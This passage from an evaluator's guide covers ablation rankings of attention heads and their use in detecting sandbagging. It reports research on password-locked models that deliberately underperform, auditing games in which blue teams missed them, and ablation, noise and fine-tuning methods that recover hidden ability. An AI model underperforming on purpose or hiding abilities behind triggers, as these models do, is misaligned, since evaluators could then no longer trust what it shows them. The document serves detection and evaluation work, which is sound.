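| Union of the top threes | h2, h3, h4, h5 | The list grows with every ranking, and so does the number of irrelevant components |

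The average also depends on which rankings the evaluator ran. Two of the three use logit difference, and weighting all three equally gives h3 an average of 2.33 and h4 an average of 3. If the evaluator first averages the two that share a metric, then averages the result with the third, the heads tie at 2.75.

The best-rank rule and the union of the top-$k$ lists both select components by their best rank. The union includes every component whose best rank is $k$ or better, while the best-rank rule selects a fixed number of components. Requiring a worst rank of $k$ or better keeps only the components that appear in every top-$k$ list.

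A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model has 10 relevant heads and 1,000 irrelevant ones. Each of three rankings independently puts a relevant head on its list with a probability of 70%, and an irrelevant one with a probability of 2%. The expected results are:

| Keep a head if it is on | Relevant heads found | Irrelevant heads included |
|---|---|---|
| all three lists | 3.4 | less than 0.1 |
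| at least two lists | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| any list | 9.7 | 59 |

Accepting heads that appear on any list finds about two more relevant heads than requiring them to appear on two lists, but it also adds about 58 irrelevant ones. The longer shortlist is worthwhile if finding one more relevant head justifies examining about 30 irrelevant ones. Real rankings use the same prompts and often the same corruption or metric, so their errors are not independent and the difference between the rules will be smaller. If a component scores low in every ranking because it has a working backup, no rule for combining the rankings can recover it.

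A safety evaluator may well accept a longer list, because missing a relevant component could mean overlooking a way to bring out a dangerous capability and giving false reassurance about the model. Examining an irrelevant component mostly wastes time. But at two hours per head, 58 more heads would take 116 hours, far more than an outside evaluator with less than a week could spare. A longer list also produces more chance findings, so the evaluator needs stricter tests or fresh prompts to confirm anything that turns up.

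A reasonable compromise is to start with the components that appear on at least two lists, then examine the other listed components in order of their best rank on any list. For a developer who plans to delete components, requiring a high place in every ranking makes more sense, because deleting an irrelevant head could damage the model for no benefit.

### Recording the result

A ranking is hard to interpret or repeat without a record of the choices behind it. The form below records those choices for the six-head example. Its details and intervals are invented, and the intervals are from before the evaluator removed h1.

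| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact release and a hash of the weights, numerical precision, system prompt |
| Components | Six attention heads, chosen from 1,024 by gradient estimates on separate questions |
| Corruption and reference prompts | Mean and resample ablation at all token positions; 1,000 harmless chemistry questions in the same format; 15 donors per target question for resampling |
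| Metric | Logit difference against the average wrong option; accuracy |
| Sample size | 300 hazardous-chemistry questions, 1,000 bootstrap resamples |
| 95% rank intervals, mean ablation, logit difference | h1 1–2, h2 1–3, h3 2–4, h4 3–5, h5 4–5, h6 6 |
| 95% rank intervals, resample ablation, logit difference | h1 1–2, h2 2–3, h3 1–3, h4 4–5, h5 4–5, h6 6 |
| 95% rank intervals, resample ablation, accuracy | h1 1–4, h2 1–3, h3 3–6, h4 1–5, h5 2–5, h6 5–6 |
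| Controls | Harmless chemistry, general reasoning and plain text; h1 general-purpose |
| Disagreements | h3 falls from 2 to 5 and h4 rises from 5 to 3 when the metric changes to accuracy |
| Decision | h2, h3 and h4 on the shortlist, h5 in reserve |

The intervals help show whether the two metrics really disagree about h3 and h4. The intervals for h3 barely overlap between metrics, so its fall is probably real. The accuracy interval for h4 is wide enough to include its ranks under logit difference, so its rise could be noise. To test this directly, the evaluator can calculate both metrics on each bootstrap resample and put an interval on the difference between a head's two ranks.

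The evaluator should also write down what the results support. Here, they would support the claim "In this version of the model, on these 300 questions, h2 was among the three of the six candidates whose ablation lowered performance most, in all three combinations of corruption and metric." They would not support the claim "The model stores its knowledge of hazardous chemistry in h2, so removing h2 would make the model safe."

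## Using the shortlist in a capability evaluation

An evaluator can use a shortlist to place probes and compare versions of a model, to test whether disturbing certain components raises the model's measured ability, or to decide which components to analyze in detail. Only disturbing components can directly show that a model can do more than it did in ordinary tests.

### Placing probes and comparing versions

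A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, such as which answer is right. A large model has hundreds of places to attach one. The shortlisted heads are a sensible place to start, because ablation has shown that performance depends on them.

Suppose a probe on h2, from the six-head example, picks the right option on 80% of the questions that the model answers wrongly. Guessing would give 25%, so this would be good reason to suspect that the model contains information about the right answers that its outputs don't reflect. It wouldn't prove that the model could use that information. Quirke's clock-time head mattered for the task but didn't seem to carry the operation that the prompt asked for.

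A developer can also rescore the shortlisted heads when the model changes. Scoring h2, h3, h4 and h5 on 300 questions takes 1,200 ablated runs, compared with 307,200 for all 1,024 heads. Suppose accuracy on hazardous chemistry falls from 70% to 40% after safety training. If a probe trained on the new version can still recover the right answers from h2, the knowledge probably remains. If the probe fails and h2's score has dropped to zero, the model may have lost the knowledge, or another component may have taken over, so the developer should repeat the full ranking. The comparison is valid only when one version was produced by further training the other, because heads with the same number in two separately trained models don't correspond.

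### Probes in an auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested probes under conditions close to a real evaluation. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Both were versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that the red team had trained to imitate a much weaker Llama model unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

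In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing Cedar and flagging all three harmless models.

The probes would have done somewhat better than the blue team did. The team had trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the blue team didn't trust the probes, partly because double negatives and repeated answer options also raised the scores. On Oak, the probes gave no higher scores when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The team noticed that those probes were unreliable because the scores did not rise when it told Oak to underperform.

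The blue team placed probes in the middle and final layers, and mostly used the final ones in case the red team had trained only the last few layers. An ablation ranking could have given them a better reason for choosing where to probe. It might not have helped much, though, since many of the false alarms came from the models' writing habits and from the ordinary conversations chosen as a baseline. Probes on shortlisted components need the same range of harmless control prompts as the ablation scores do.

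### Perturbing components to raise measured ability

If disabling some components makes a model better at a test, the model had an ability that the ordinary test missed. Zero ablation adds no information about the task, so the model cannot have learned the answers from it. An evaluator could search for such components as follows:

1. Score every component on half of the questions.
2. Choose a group with strongly negative scores, and ablate the whole group.
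3. Measure accuracy on the other half of the questions, and compare it with the accuracy after ablating matched random sets.
4. Repeat the test with control prompts, to see whether the ablation has changed the model more broadly.

The shortlist from the previous section contains the components with the highest positive scores, and ablating those makes the model worse. To find components whose ablation improves the model, the evaluator also has to check the lowest scores in the ranking. Ablating low-scoring components can be informative even when the model scores at chance, because its accuracy can still rise a long way.

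A successful perturbation is evidence about the model's behaviour even if the ranking was wrong about why the components mattered. Failure is weak evidence, because the evaluator may have chosen the wrong components or perturbed them in the wrong way.

### What a negative score may mean

A component may have a negative score because it suppresses the ability or because it interferes with the task for some ordinary reason, or the score may be noise. (Where a model can decline to answer, the component may instead make refusals more likely.)

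Of the explanations for a negative score, noise is the easiest to underestimate. Suppose that ablating an irrelevant head changes whether the model is right on 16 of 400 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance of at least 14 gains, which would raise accuracy by at least 3 points, is about 0.2%. Among 1,024 such heads, about two would therefore score −3 points or lower by chance, putting them at the bottom of the ranking. Testing the chosen heads on new questions guards against this.

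Components also commonly interfere with a task in models that nobody trained to hide anything. In GPT-2 small, for example, the negative name movers lower the correct name's logit. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Kovaleva and colleagues that suppressing certain heads can improve a model's accuracy on a task.

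Even when a model is deliberately answering wrongly, a negative score does not show that the component does the suppressing. To avoid the right answer reliably, a model has to know what it is. Suppose head A recalls the answer and head B steers the model away from it when the prompt calls for underperformance. On four-option questions, the results might be:

| Ablated | Accuracy when sandbagging | Score | Accuracy when honest | Score |
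|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | | 90% | |
| Head A | 25% | −0.20 | 25% | +0.65 |
| Head B | 90% | −0.85 | 90% | 0 |

Both heads have negative scores under sandbagging, but ablating head A only raises accuracy from 5% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. This rise is evidence that the model was avoiding right answers, but the 5% accuracy was already evidence of that. Only accuracy well above chance would show that the ablation had recovered the ability.

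Comparing the two conditions helps distinguish between the explanations. If head B suppresses the ability only when the model is sandbagging, ablating it should make little difference under an honest prompt. A head that interferes for ordinary reasons should have a negative score under both prompts. The two prompts should be similar in length and style, since a long or unusual instruction could itself cause interference.

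An evaluator may not have a prompt that makes a suspected sandbagger answer honestly. The evaluator can instead use prefill, which means starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. Prefill often recovers only some of the ability, so the comparison will be less clear.

### Heads that recover sandbagged ability

Niyigaba and colleagues provide the best evidence that disabling specific heads can undo sandbagging. They selected heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when a model underperformed, rather than using ablation scores.

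The researchers tested four open models: Mistral 24B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model answered the same 400 MMLU questions twice, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with a prompt that gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. They recorded every attention head's output at the last token of the prompt.

They then measured how closely each pair of heads varied together across the questions. A head's output is a long list of numbers, so they reduced each list to its main directions of variation and calculated a set of correlations $\rho_{ij,r}$ between heads $i$ and $j$. They combined these into one measure of similarity:

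$$S_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_r \log\left(1-\rho_{ij,r}^2\right)$$

The logarithm gives more weight to strong relationships. A correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.14, while a correlation of 0.9 contributes 0.83.

For each condition, they connected the 25% of pairs with the highest similarity. They also divided the heads into communities, or groups of heads that tended to vary together when the model answered honestly, and kept those groups fixed. Each head's connectivity $k_i$ was the number of its connections inside its own community, divided by the number of other heads in the model. The selection score was the change between conditions:

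$$\Delta_i = k_i^{\text{sandbagging}} - k_i^{\text{honest}}$$

They chose the heads with the largest falls, taking a number from each community in proportion to its size.

The researchers repeated this with four standard methods of finding communities, which gave 16 combinations of model and method. Average connectivity was lower under sandbagging in all 16, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24 points. On Mistral and Qwen, other prompts, including ones that asked for random answers or refusals, changed it by at most 0.21 points.

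Next, they zeroed the chosen heads at the last prompt token and changed nothing else. As controls, they zeroed equal numbers of random heads, chosen in three ways with 20 draws each. The first control drew heads from anywhere in the model, the second matched the chosen heads layer by layer, and the third matched their number of connections. In all 16 combinations, zeroing the chosen heads recovered more accuracy than the mean of each control. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points.

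The researchers give exact results for zero ablation on two of the models, for MMLU, WMDP and ARC's school science questions. Accuracy under the sandbagging prompt was:

| Model and test | No ablation | Random heads ablated | Chosen heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, MMLU | 24.25% | 22.40% | 53.00% |
| Mistral 24B, WMDP | 24.75% | 22.15% | 45.50% |
| Mistral 24B, ARC | 16.50% | 14.05% | 60.50% |
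| Qwen3 32B, MMLU | 27.25% | 27.05% | 64.75% |
| Qwen3 32B, WMDP | 30.25% | 28.10% | 61.25% |
| Qwen3 32B, ARC | 17.75% | 16.90% | 81.50% |

All six results with the chosen heads are far above chance, so the ablation did more than stop the models from avoiding right answers. Beating the mean of random draws is a fairly weak standard, but on MMLU the chosen heads beat it by 12 times the spread between draws in Mistral and 9 times in Qwen. The size of the gain is less certain. On the full MMLU test of 13,228 questions, Mistral gained between 12.15 and 18.02 points, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, compared with 28.75 points in the table.

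The chosen heads had outputs about as large as those of random heads in the same layers, or slightly larger, so they weren't simply inactive. Ablating random heads with outputs of similar size did not reproduce the gain.

The evidence is weaker for models trained to underperform. Niyigaba and colleagues tested four versions of Mistral that answered correctly only when given a password. They found the heads by comparing each locked model with the same model after prefill, without using the password. Adding the ablation raised accuracy by at most 0.54 points when combined with prefill and at most 1.35 points when combined with a prompt containing five worked examples.

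Training small adjustments to the chosen heads on correct demonstrations worked better, reaching 39% to 57% accuracy and beating fine-tuning of the whole model on three of the four. But prefill alone beat the trained adjustments on two of them, reaching 57.03% and 60.81%.

The researchers also compared their method with choosing the heads whose activations changed most between conditions. Their method gave accuracy 1.08 to 50 points higher in each of nine settings with trained sandbaggers, including Cedar. The comparison lists no accuracy before ablation, so it doesn't show how much of the ability either method recovered.

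All three main tests are multiple-choice. In the prompted experiments, the researchers already knew how to make each model answer honestly. They also say their methods do not establish a concrete causal relationship between the connection patterns and sandbagging.

### Whether an ablation ranking would do as well

Niyigaba and colleagues did not compare their chosen heads with an ablation ranking, so their results can't show that such a ranking would have identified equally useful heads. A direct test would use the same models, questions and number of heads, and ablate at the same token position. It would compare the heads with the most negative ablation scores under the sandbagging prompt, the heads with the largest falls in connectivity, and several random groups of heads. The researchers would choose every group using one set of questions, then measure accuracy on another set under both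 prompts.

Either result is plausible. Ablation scores directly measure a head's effect on the answer, whereas a head could lose connections without affecting the answer. But if several heads can each suppress the right answer, ablating one leaves the others to suppress it, so all of them would score near zero. The connectivity method could still identify them as a group. A fair test should therefore include rankings from joint ablations as well as single ones.

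The ablation ranking also needs far more compute than the connectivity method. Scoring 1,024 heads on 400 questions takes 409,600 ablated runs. The connectivity method takes 400 runs in each of two conditions, plus another 400 if a separate set of questions defines the communities, for a total of 1,200. Estimating the ablation scores with gradients would bring the number of runs much closer to 1,200, but might miss some of the heads.

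The test would also have to include models trained to sandbag, and whoever chooses the heads could not know the password. Success only on models prompted to sandbag would be weak evidence that the method works on trained ones, because the ablation added little on the password-locked Mistral models.

### Noise as an untargeted alternative

An evaluator can also disturb the whole model at random. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added Gaussian noise to the weights and checked whether performance improved. They reasoned that noise should rarely improve a model much if it is already performing as well as it can, but may disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform.

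They increased the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five random draws, and calculated

$$\phi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy with noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

The ratio never exceeded 1.143 for models under normal instructions. It ranged from 1.178 to 10.286 for sandbagging models, which included models instructed to underperform and two password-locked models. In another test, Mistral Large was given a note saying that doing too well in arithmetic would prevent its deployment, but it was not told to underperform. Noise raised its accuracy on 30 math problems from 66.6% to 100%.

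A high ratio can exaggerate how much ability has returned. If a model scores 5% on a four-option test and noise reduces it to guessing, its accuracy rises to 25%, a ratio of 5. The increase would still be a sign of sandbagging, but the evaluator would have learned little about the model's real ability. The result for Mistral Large isn't exaggerated in this way, because guessing could not solve all 30 problems.

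The method takes about 500 evaluations, roughly half as many as ablating 1,024 heads one at a time, and the evaluator needs no matched prompts or access to activations. But the noise damages everything, including the ability under test. Tice and colleagues note that harder tasks may depend on more fragile behaviour. They also note that they had only one case in which a model underperformed without instructions or training to do so.

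Niyigaba and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted disturbance under sandbagging prompts. Noise raised MMLU accuracy to 33.00% in Mistral and 56.45% in Qwen, while ablating the chosen heads raised it to 53.00% and 64.75%. Ablating the chosen heads also worked better than noise on WMDP and ARC in both models. These results are a good reason to choose components carefully when an honest condition is available for comparison.

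Noise has been much less reliable on other trained sandbaggers. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where Cedar and Oak underperformed, compared with 1.038 where they performed well. The effect remained when the models were given their passwords, so an evaluator would struggle to tell sandbagging from an ordinary improvement. By comparison, the two locked models that Tice and colleagues tested had ratios of 5.0 and 3.12. The red team's models may have been harder to disrupt because they had learned to imitate a real weaker model.

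### Fine-tuning as the method to beat

In the second phase of the auditing game, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned four of the five models, each on a single transcript of a correct solution, and looked for an improvement on the test. Fine-tuning fully restored Cedar's performance, and the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one harmless model, for a total of two correct classifications out of five.

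They ran out of time to try the hacking challenges on Oak. When Taylor and colleagues tried them after the game, training Oak on a single demonstration raised its performance by about 35 points. Training it on other kinds of task had almost no effect on the hacking challenges, so the demonstration has to match the task on which the model underperforms.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) likewise found fine-tuning especially effective at restoring suppressed knowledge. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and has a correct demonstration should therefore usually try that before searching for components.

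Fine-tuning can also improve a model that was not hiding anything. One harmless model in the game gained 10 points on a difficult science test after a single demonstration. Oak's 35-point gain was also much larger than the 13 points it gained from the password. If zero-ablating a few heads produces a similar gain on fresh questions, the demonstration probably did not teach the model the whole ability.

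Perturbing components may also be useful when nobody can supply a good demonstration. Taylor and colleagues give open-ended research as an example, and warn that training a reasoning model on another model's solutions could disrupt its style of reasoning. But ranking components for such a task requires a reliable way to judge the results, which may be as hard to obtain as a good demonstration.

### Deciding where to spend detailed analysis

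Detailed analysis means finding out what a component responds to and what it passes on. An evaluator might check which tokens an attention head attends to, swap its activations between matched prompts, or examine an MLP block neuron by neuron. This can take hours per component, so it makes sense to start with components that matter on fresh questions and are reasonably specific to the capability.

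The most useful result for an evaluation would be a new prompt to try. Oak's password was the indentation of its tool descriptions. It underperformed when they had the usual four spaces and did better when they had two, which an evaluator would be unlikely to guess. Nobody has tried this analysis on Oak, but if one of its heads had a strongly negative score on hacking challenges, swapping that head's activations between prompts with small formatting differences might have revealed that indentation mattered. The evaluator could then check this prediction with ordinary prompts, and the check would not depend on every detail of the analysis being right.

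A component's description can mislead. Taylor and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features in Cedar and Oak after the game. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might suggest deliberate underperformance. But in the original Llama model, the most active feature on the same tests concerned explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues suggest ablating such features to see whether performance changes, which would be stronger evidence than the features' labels.

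An outside evaluator with less than a week may have time to analyse only two or three components. A developer who expects to test many versions of the same model has more to gain from such analysis, because a finding about one version may help with the next.

### Scores from an underperforming model

If a model is underperforming during the ablation runs, the scores reflect how it produces its poor answers and can seriously mislead anyone trying to find where an ability comes from. In the earlier example, head A is essential to the honest model but has a negative score when the model is sandbagging.

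The best check is to rank the components under both conditions and compare the results. A head that scores +0.65 in one and −0.20 in the other probably carries information that the model uses in both. If no honest prompt exists, the evaluator can fine-tune a copy of the model on a few demonstrations, rank the copy's components, and then test the top-ranked ones in the original model. This only partly solves the problem, because fine-tuning may have changed which components the copy relies on.

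If the model shows no sign of the ability under any condition, a ranking can't locate that ability, though it may still identify components that suppress performance.

### Damage and the limits of ability

An importance score sets no upper limit on what the model could achieve with better prompts, more attempts, tools or further training. If a model scores 70% and ablating component h2 lowers this to 45%, its best possible score could be 75% or 100%.

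If a developer ablates every shortlisted component and the ability disappears, the model may still be able to relearn it quickly using other components. To claim that the removal is durable, the developer would have to fine-tune the ablated model on relevant examples and test it again. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of training the developer tried.

### Localisation and editing

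The place where a model stores or uses information isn't necessarily the best place to change its behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could state correctly. For each fact, they measured how much restoring the activations of five neighbouring MLP layers helped the model recover the right answer from a noisy prompt. They then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of a single layer so that the model would give a false answer.

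Localisation by restoration effect was a poor guide to how well edits to a layer worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between restoration effect and editing success was −0.13. Across layers, the restoration effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in editing success, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%. Together they explained 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for localisation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the restoration effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They also reached the same conclusion when they replaced restoration with zeroing the model's internal representations, which is closer to ablation. Their explanation is that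 a change in one layer can override information from several others, so a fact can be editable in layers that don't normally store it.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows that it targeted the right location. They tested the truthfulness of a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads, using probes to identify the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to those heads worked much better than adding it to random heads.

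The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each group. Random groups often did as well as the chosen heads, and both did nearly as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that each produced the same improvement alone. The success of a trained edit was therefore almost no evidence that truthfulness depended on the edited heads.

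The sandbagging results partly agree. When Niyigaba and colleagues trained adjustments to random heads in Mistral, accuracy on MMLU rose to 55.11%, slightly higher than when they zeroed the chosen heads. But training adjustments to the chosen heads raised it to 71.35%, so location still mattered. An evaluator who wants evidence about location should rely on perturbations without training, because their effect depends more on which heads are chosen. Trained adjustments are better for finding out how much the model can do.

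The two studies are a reason not to assume that high-scoring components are also the best places to edit or train, though neither is a reason to distrust ablation scores as measures of what happens when someone removes a component. The evaluator can check whether high-scoring components are better places to intervene by applying the same intervention to unlisted components in the same layers. If the unlisted components work just as well, the ranking has not helped the evaluator choose where to edit or train. Matching the layers is important because the choice of layer explained most of the result in the experiments by Hase and colleagues.

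### When to stop or return to behavioural tests

The evaluator should set a time limit before starting, perhaps one day of a five-day evaluation, and return to behavioural tests when it runs out. Several results would justify returning sooner:

- The model shows none of the ability under any prompt, and ablating the components with negative scores does not bring accuracy above chance. Better prompts, fine-tuning or easier versions of the task are more likely to help.
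- The listed components do no better than matched random sets on fresh questions. The evaluator can try one different corruption or metric if the earlier checks suggested a problem, but repeated changes make a lucky result more likely.
- Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations gives higher performance than any perturbation. The fine-tuned model then becomes the better one to test.
- A perturbed model reaches the level of ability that would change the decision about its release. The evaluator no longer needs to explain the heads before acting on the result, and should run that version on longer and more realistic tasks.
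- Detailed analysis produces a specific prediction, such as a change in formatting that should improve performance. Testing the prediction with ordinary prompts is quicker than analysing more components.

If no perturbation raises performance, the reporting form should list the components, interventions and questions used. The evaluator should not count the null result as evidence that the ability is absent unless the same procedure has recovered a hidden ability in a similar model, and even then it would be evidence only against that kind of sandbagging.
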